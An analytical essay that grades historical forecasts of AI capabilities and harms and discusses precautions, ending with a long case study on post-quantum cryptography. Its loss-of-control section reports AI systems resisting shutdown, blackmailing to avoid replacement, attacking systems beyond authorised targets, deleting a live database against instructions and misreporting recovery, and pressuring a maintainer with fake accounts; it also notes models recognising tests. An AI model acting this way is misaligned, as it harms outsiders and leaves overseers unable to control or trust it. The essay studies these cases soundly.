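AI improved especially fast at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (李, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, 2026). Models improved less at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI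 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and none met the institute's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Whether a computer can check the answers to a task is a partial guide to which abilities AI will gain next. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard in choosing a research topic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around 2024, and suggested that it may not have done so on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. This guide identifies a broad class of abilities but doesn't predict when any of them will arrive.

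### The malicious uses listed in 2018

Forecasts of harm from AI are also plentiful, and two well-known documents contain lists in which every item can be graded. In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report describes, without giving probabilities, attacks they thought were already possible or would plausibly become possible within five years.

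| Attack described in 2018 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated, personalised fraud | True. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | True. In 2024 a Google AI agent found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program |
| Automated hacking | True. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations |
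| Attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data | Common in research, with few known cases of serious loss |
| Terrorists using autonomous drones or vehicles, alone or in swarms | No known large attack, though armies use AI-guided drones |
| Automated state surveillance of dissidents | True, but under way in China before 2018 |
| Fabricated video and audio of public figures | True by 2023 |
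| Automated and personalised propaganda | Attempts are common, with little sign of large effects |

Most of the digital and political forecasts were right about the mechanism, but several of the harms came later than predicted. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the hacking campaign, which took place more than two years after the five-year forecast period ended. AI's hacking ability has kept growing since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

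Most of the physical attacks described in the 2018 report have not happened. In one scenario, an office-cleaning robot hid a bomb and detonated it when it recognised a finance minister's face. A criminal can copy fraud software almost for free, but an assassin needs hardware, explosives and access to the building. Terrorists also have simpler methods. Governments restrict explosives for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would be hard to show whether the forecast was a false alarm.

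The list also had a serious gap, since none of its main scenarios concerned fake sexual images of real people, which were already circulating online. The company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos in 2019 and classified 96% of them as pornographic. Journalists had warned about the problem in 2017, but a planner who relied on these experts would have prepared for fakes of politicians and neglected the people shown in fake sexual images, who were far more common victims.

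### The language-model risks listed in 2021

Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They grouped them into six areas:

| Area | Examples | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Stereotypes, worse results in some languages | True, and already observed in 2021 |
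| Information hazards | Revealing or inferring private facts | Demonstrated in tests, with fewer known cases of damage |
| Misinformation | False medical or legal advice | True |
| Malicious uses | Fraud, harmful code, cheaper and more effective disinformation | True for fraud and code; disinformation is cheaper but not clearly more effective |
| Human–computer interaction | Excessive trust in systems that seem human | True |
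| Automation, access and environment | Energy use, worse jobs, less creative work | Energy use rose; the effects on work are disputed |

Documented cases exist in every area. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT, and courts in many countries have since caught hundreds of similar filings. In 2025 doctors described a man who had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT.

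This is a very high hit rate, but most of the entries name only a class of outcome or a mechanism, and some described problems that already existed. In a 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues separated observed risks from anticipated ones. The list does improve on the fears that recur with every new medium, because it covers harms that critics of radio and television did not worry about, such as a machine inventing a legal precedent or people confiding in it as if it understood them. Weidinger and colleagues could predict these harms because they knew how language models work. For example, a system trained to produce likely text will sometimes produce text that is plausible but false.

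Incident databases can also test how complete a list of risks is, because they record what went wrong. The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from news reports, and Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new cases there in 2024, up from 149 the year before. Use of AI also grew quickly, and journalists tire of familiar stories, so the totals are a poor measure of the rate of harm. The databases are more useful for finding kinds of harm that a list left out. Weidinger and colleagues covered only language models, so their list excludes most fake images, and none of its 21 risks was an AI agent damaging property or attacking outsiders on its own initiative.

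### Feared misuse and actual misuse

Forecasters who named the right harms often misjudged which would be common. OpenAI described such a case in March 2022 in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*. Before releasing GPT-3, it had worried most about political influence campaigns and designed its rules and monitoring accordingly. It then caught hundreds of people misusing the model, many in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

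In 2024, Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google studied about 200 news reports of people misusing AI systems that generate text, images or sound. Impersonation and fake images of people were the most common methods, and most cases took little technical skill. The most common goal was to sway public opinion, at 27% of cases, so OpenAI's original worry had some basis. But reporters may be more likely to cover political cases than spam, which would inflate that share.

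Forecasts that AI would harm elections could be checked against the elections of 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts and leaders, and warned that AI would worsen it in elections. Within days, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

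Studies published afterwards found less damage than expected:

- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, looked at 112 national elections and found signs of AI interference in 19. It found no clear evidence that this had changed a result.
- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.
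- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections.

Meta was assessing its own platforms, and nobody can rule out an effect in a close race. Regulators and companies also took precautions, such as an American ruling that made AI voices in unsolicited calls illegal. But Kapoor and Narayanan's finding suggests that precautions were not the main reason. Politicians could already mislead people cheaply, so an even cheaper method made little difference. The forecast that AI would decide elections therefore looks wrong for 2024, although the forecast of convincing fakes was right.

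### Attachment to chatbots

The earliest accurate warning about chatbots came from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote one of the first. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's words into questions, without understanding them. He was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that even brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in ordinary people, and he argued against using computers as therapists.

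Weizenbaum identified the mechanism of harm without forecasting any capability, because ELIZA was already convincing enough to show it. He did not predict when the harm would occur or estimate how many people it might affect, and few people used such programs for several decades.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a four-week trial of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT earlier that year, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. This does not establish that heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use the chatbot more.

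The best-known lawsuits concern Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court ruled on what caused the deaths. The cases are strong evidence that people form the attachment Weizenbaum described, but weaker evidence of how often it does serious harm.

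### Loss of control

The most extreme forecast about AI is that people will lose control of it. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He gave no date and said little about how it would happen. Norbert Wiener, whose forecast of mass unemployment had failed, was more specific in a 1960 *Science* article. He argued that machines that learn might act faster than people could follow, so people might not be able to intervene before the damage was done. People would therefore need to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted.

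Turing's forecast has not come true, and without a deadline it can't be a false alarm either. Wiener's mechanism is easier to look for, and researchers have found versions of it in tests:

- **Shutdown:** In 2025 Palisade Research set OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down. In 79 of 100 runs o3 sabotaged the shutdown program. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven.
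- **Blackmail:** Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email in 2025. Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave few other options, and knew of no such case in real use.
- **Exceeding the task:** OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible assignments in 2026 to see whether they would go beyond what it had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked or entered systems outside the authorised target in 48% of cases, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

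Tests like these show what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Real incidents have been smaller. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then said the data could not be recovered, although the customer later recovered it.

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the situation, telling the model that the target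 was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

This is evidence against the reassuring explanation that the model attacked only because it took the target to be fictional. It also shows that an AI system can deceive and attack outsiders when nobody has asked it to. It does not show how the model would behave with its safeguards on, that it wanted power, or that it would have resisted being switched off. The incident fits Wiener's warning about badly specified purposes better than Turing's warning about machines taking control. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but this is less encouraging because they also said more often that they were being tested.

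Forecasters disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so short-term accuracy does not settle the disagreement. The superforecasters predicted AI test scores less accurately than the experts did, but that alone does not show that their risk estimates are too low.

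### The AI forecasts compared

Nearly all the capability forecasts here have dates, but almost none of the harm forecasts do, so the harm forecasts were harder to prove wrong. The forecast about harm to the 2024 elections did have a date, and it was wrong. The forecasts in the 2018 and 2021 lists mostly covered only how harm would happen. They were good on fraud, hacking and false advice, and poor on attacks that needed physical equipment.

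The table uses the same scale as before and notes where a forecast gives a date or a standard but skips a lower level.

| Year and author | Capability or harm | How specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951, Turing | Harm: machines will take control | 1 | Has not occurred; no deadline |
| 1957–58, Simon and Newell | Capability: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1, plus a standard and a date | About 30 years late |
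| 1960, Wiener | Harm: fast machines will pursue purposes people did not intend | 2 | Seen in tests and small incidents |
| 1965, Simon | Capability: machines able to do any human work within twenty years | 1, plus a standard and a date | False |
| 1976, Weizenbaum | Harm: people will form delusions about programs that seem to understand them | 2 | True; how often it does serious harm is unclear |
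| 2016, survey of AI researchers | Capability: matching the best Putnam entrants by about 2050 | 1, plus a standard and a date | True about 25 years early |
| 2016, survey of AI researchers | Capability: folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022 | 1, plus a standard and a date | False |
| 2018, Brundage and colleagues | Harm: automated fraud and hacking, plausible within five years | 2, plus a loose date | True; hacking came late |
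| 2018, Brundage and colleagues | Harm: terrorist attacks with autonomous drones or vehicles, plausible within five years | 2, plus a loose date | No known large attack |
| 2021, Weidinger and colleagues | Harm: false medical and legal advice will injure people or cost them money | 2 | True |
| 2021, Weidinger and colleagues | Harm: cheaper and more effective disinformation | 2 | Cheaper; not clearly more effective |
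| 2022, superforecasters | Capability: only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 1, plus a standard and a date | It happened |
| 2024, World Economic Forum | Harm: misinformation, worsened by AI, will be the most severe global risk for two years | 2, plus a severity and a date | Not borne out in the 2024 elections |
| January 2026, Cotra | Capability: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | 1, plus a standard and a date | Close; up to 27 hours in November |
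| March 2026, Cotra | Capability: a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | 1, plus a standard and a date | Far above the November measurement |

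## Safety work that does not wait for a capability forecast

Forecasters have expected some AI abilities too early and others too late, but this matters more for some precautions than for others. A hospital that keeps copies of its records offline can recover from an attack by a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent. But nobody can stop a chatbot from explaining a dangerous technique without knowing roughly what the technique is. We can therefore sort hazards by how much people must know about a capability to prevent the harm:

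| What people must know in advance | AI example | How the precaution can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the capability | Fixing software flaws, using strong authentication and reporting incidents | The first incident does irreversible damage |
| Which ability is dangerous, but not when it will arrive | Restricting a model once it passes a hacking test | The test misses the ability, or leaves too little time to act |
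| How the harm works | Blocking requests for help with attacks on encryption | The attack takes a form that nobody recognises |

### Defences that work against any attacker

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would soon threaten well-defended computer systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The alliance told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. This advice is useful even if the capability forecast is wrong by ten years, because companies that follow it will be better protected against ordinary criminals.

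OpenAI, Anthropic and others made a similar case in an open letter that August. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they wanted defenders to use AI to fix "weaknesses that have accumulated for years". Those weaknesses predate the models that might exploit them, so defenders can start work without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

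Incident reporting also helps with harms that nobody listed in advance. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. DeepMind's 2021 list had left out this kind of incident. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A regulator who receives such reports doesn't have to guess what will go wrong. But reports can only help prevent later accidents, so they offer little protection if the first one is a catastrophe.

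A precaution that covers many hazards can also be worthwhile when most warnings are wrong. In the earlier example of 40 forecast harms with a 30% hit rate, a separate precaution against a harm was worthwhile only if the loss from that harm was more than about 3.3 times the precaution's cost. Suppose one broad measure costs five times as much as a single precaution but protects against ten of the harms. About three of the ten will occur, so the measure is worthwhile if the loss from each is more than about 1.7 times the cost of a single precaution.

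### Commitments that depend on a test

A company can also promise to act when a model reaches a certain level of ability, without predicting when that will happen. In April 2025 OpenAI published updated thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model would count as "critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. About 17 months later OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the critical threshold. It planned to release the model widely but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

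Tests don't always give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this. Acting on such doubt will produce some false alarms, but the alternative is to wait for proof while people are already using the model.

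Two weaknesses are harder to fix. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and newer Claude models seem to recognise tests more often. The companies also write their own thresholds and judge their own results. Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced its restrictions, so they had a financial reason to want a wide release.

A threshold also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose that a company needs six months to build a safeguard, and that the dangerous ability grows at the same rate as METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months. In six months the ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, so the company must start work by the time a model reaches about 31% of the dangerous level. At the older rate of one doubling every 210 days, it could wait until the model reached about 55%. The company can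 make this commitment without predicting a date, but it must estimate how fast the ability is growing.

### Safeguards that require the mechanism

In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This requires identifying dangerous requests, but a student asking for help with the mathematics of encryption may send almost the same question as an attacker. A filter that blocks both also obstructs researchers who look for weaknesses so that somebody can fix them.

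The two companies are keeping their methods secret, which makes it harder for attackers to copy the work but also harder for other AI developers to block the right requests. The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1940 had the same problem with colleagues who did not know the secret.

### Post-quantum cryptography, 1994–2026

The same announcement completed one of the clearest examples of a defence that outlasted the forecast behind it. Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no prior contact set up a shared secret key, and lets a user check who signed a piece of software. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows how to recover primes of several hundred digits from their product in a reasonable time. The encryption method RSA relies on this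 problem, and another widely used method relies on a similar one involving elliptic curves.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. No such machine existed, but an eavesdropper could store encrypted messages and read them once one was built.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca later put the case for starting early into a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the old systems, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break them. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will leak. Suppose that medical records must stay private for ten years and that replacing the systems takes eight. A hospital then needs to start now unless it is confident that nobody will be able to break the encryption within 18 years, but it doesn't have to predict the year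 when somebody will.

Governments followed this reasoning, though slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor shows how a quantum computer could break public-key cryptography |
| August 2015 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) announces that it will move to quantum-resistant methods |
| December 2016 | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for proposals |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes its first three standards |
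| June 2026 | President Trump signs an order to speed up the change |
| 2 December 2026 | The NSA names discoveries by AI companies as a threat alongside quantum computing |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that each found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |

Until late 2026, the expected threat was a quantum computer. In September, NSA (2026) still presented its new measures for national security systems as protection against "the emerging threats posed by quantum computing". Two months later, the agency told the owners of those systems to move faster, citing what AI companies had disclosed.

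Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not immediately threaten the public, but they named no algorithms, so outsiders have had to guess the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography software for the Go programming language, reasoned that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without progress on quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned none. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his conclusion that common elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that somebody had broken one of these curves. But cryptographers call a method "broken" even when an attack is only somewhat faster than it should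 be.

If Valsorda is right, the forecasters correctly predicted what would fail but not why. When the NSA announced its plans in 2015, some cryptographers did speculate that it had secretly found a weakness in elliptic curves, but the official reason for replacing them was the threat from quantum computers.

The defence still applied because NIST had replaced the vulnerable mathematics instead of trying to stop one kind of attacker. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards rely on different principles and don't share the weaknesses. NIST took seven years and eight months to go from its call for proposals to finished standards. If it had started only when the AI companies announced their findings, the same process would have run until August 2034.

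### What the quantum forecast got wrong

Luck also played a part. Two of NIST's new standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, five days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking certain lattice problems. The work it requires grows much more slowly with one measure of the lattice's size than cryptographers had believed.

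*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by cryptographers whom Anthropic had consulted, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. That is more than any computer could ever perform, and much more than earlier attacks needed. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concluded that the method does not break lattice-based cryptography. But Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). AI could have found the more serious flaw in the new mathematics instead of the old.

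The group therefore recommended combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both. If each method has a 10% chance of failing within a decade and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because an AI system good enough at mathematics to break one may also break the other. The group also wanted cryptographic agility, meaning systems that let engineers replace an algorithm quickly. The agency's December advice included agility too, along with an inventory of every place where an organisation uses cryptography, and organisations can do both without knowing who will find the next weakness.

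The quantum forecast also affected which repairs came first. A quantum computer built in 2035 could read messages recorded in 2026, but it could not retroactively forge a signature on a 2026 software update. Engineers therefore had good reason to upgrade encryption before signatures. By October 2025, more than half of human web traffic through Cloudflare, a large network company, used post-quantum encryption, but hardly any websites used post-quantum signatures. A practical attack that ran on ordinary computers, however, would threaten signatures immediately. NSA (2026) warned that the signature checks built into some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment.

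Many organisations had also treated the problem as distant. The June order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. Soghoian fears that an upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 repairs, done without the years of planning and testing, could take down important systems. New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

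### Preparing for the wrong attack

Other preparations for quantum computers have been less successful. SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum attack, was still under consideration by NIST in July 2022. That month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in about an hour on a single ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a similar result from July 2026, in which researchers used a Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature method also designed to resist quantum attack.

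The designers lost years of work, but neither attack is known to have hurt anyone, because the two methods were still candidates and public testing caught the failures before many people relied on them. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE with real web users in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed those users' messages.

Password rules did more damage. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote guidance that led many organisations to require passwords with capitals, digits and symbols, and to make people change them every few months. The rules were designed to stop attackers who guess passwords by trying many combinations. Users responded by turning "Summer1!" into "Summer2!". Researchers at the University of North Carolina studied about 7,700 old accounts in 2010 and found that, for 17% of the accounts, someone who knew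 a previous password could guess the next one within five tries.

Meanwhile, criminals tricked people into typing their passwords into fake websites, or stole passwords from one site and tried them on others. A complicated password does not stop the first method and does little against the second if its owner reuses it. NIST withdrew most of the advice in 2017, and Burr told The Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of it.

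By contrast, Google began requiring its employees to log in with a physical security key in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost control of a work account to such a trick. Burr's rules had protected against one way of learning a password, but a security key makes a stolen password much less useful, so it protects the account even when the owner gives the password away.

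### Is it worth trying to look ahead?

Some writers think early work on AI's harms is mostly futile. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, observes in *The Unpredicted* (The Technium) that science fiction failed to foresee the internet but produced hundreds of stories about disastrous AI. He argues that early regulation is "unlikely to work" because people can imagine many harms from AI without knowing which ones will be real.

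This is a good objection to rules written for a single technology, such as the 1984 privacy law that covered cable companies but not websites, but a weaker one to broader rules like the privacy code of 1973. The cryptography case also counts against Kelly, because NIST produced a useful replacement without knowing how the old methods would fail. The internet's engineers also foresaw some of its harms, though novelists may have missed the internet itself.

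The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different objection in *If and Then*, a 2007 article about nanotechnology. He argued that speculative ethics starts with a possibility ("if we could abolish ageing") and moves to a consequence that seems urgent, so readers forget that nobody has established the first part. He thought this wastes ethical concern, which is scarce. The nanotechnology debate of the early 2000s offers some support, because many people worried about tiny machines that would copy themselves until they consumed the planet, while the danger from nanoparticles was more realistic.

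Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most important ethical work and leave new science without guidance. In her view, a question's importance depends on how much is at stake, not on how speculative it is.

Cryptographers who worked on quantum-resistant methods in the 1990s reasoned that if somebody built a large quantum computer, secrets would leak. Nordmann distrusted this kind of reasoning, but their work was still worthwhile, which supports Roache. However, Shor had proved that such a computer could break widely used encryption, and nobody had proved anything comparable about the self-copying machines. Roache's test also gives little help in choosing between two speculative dangers with equally high stakes. In that case, it helps to consider whether the mechanism of each danger is known and whether the precautions would be useful even if the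 danger never arrived.

A more modest defence of early work accepts that people are bad at predicting how a technology will affect society. Its supporters want researchers to ask what could go wrong if plausible extensions of today's systems gained a certain ability, without estimating how likely that is. This fits the commitments that depend on a test, since a company can decide what to do about a model that is good at hacking before it has one. The method worked less well for the experts of 2018, who described drone attacks by terrorists but left out fake sexual images, although both were plausible extensions of the technology of the time. Someone still has to estimate how common each hazard will be before deciding how much to spend on it.

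In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Agility, offline copies and incident reports are all forms of resilience that work even when forecasts are wrong. But resilience alone would not have been enough. An organisation that could replace its encryption in a day would still have needed a replacement, which mathematicians had spent years working on because of a specific warning.

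Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked in a 2018 talk whether foreseeing a technology's effects helps anyone change them. Someone in eighteenth-century Britain who understood how important the industrial revolution would be might still have had no good way to improve its long-term effects. In cryptography, by contrast, NIST could choose standards that much of the world would adopt, and a handful of companies could build them into browsers, phones and servers. Nobody has comparable control over how millions of people treat a chatbot that seems to understand them. Joseph Weizenbaum warned in 1976 about the danger of how people treat such programs, but he could not make anyone act on the warning.
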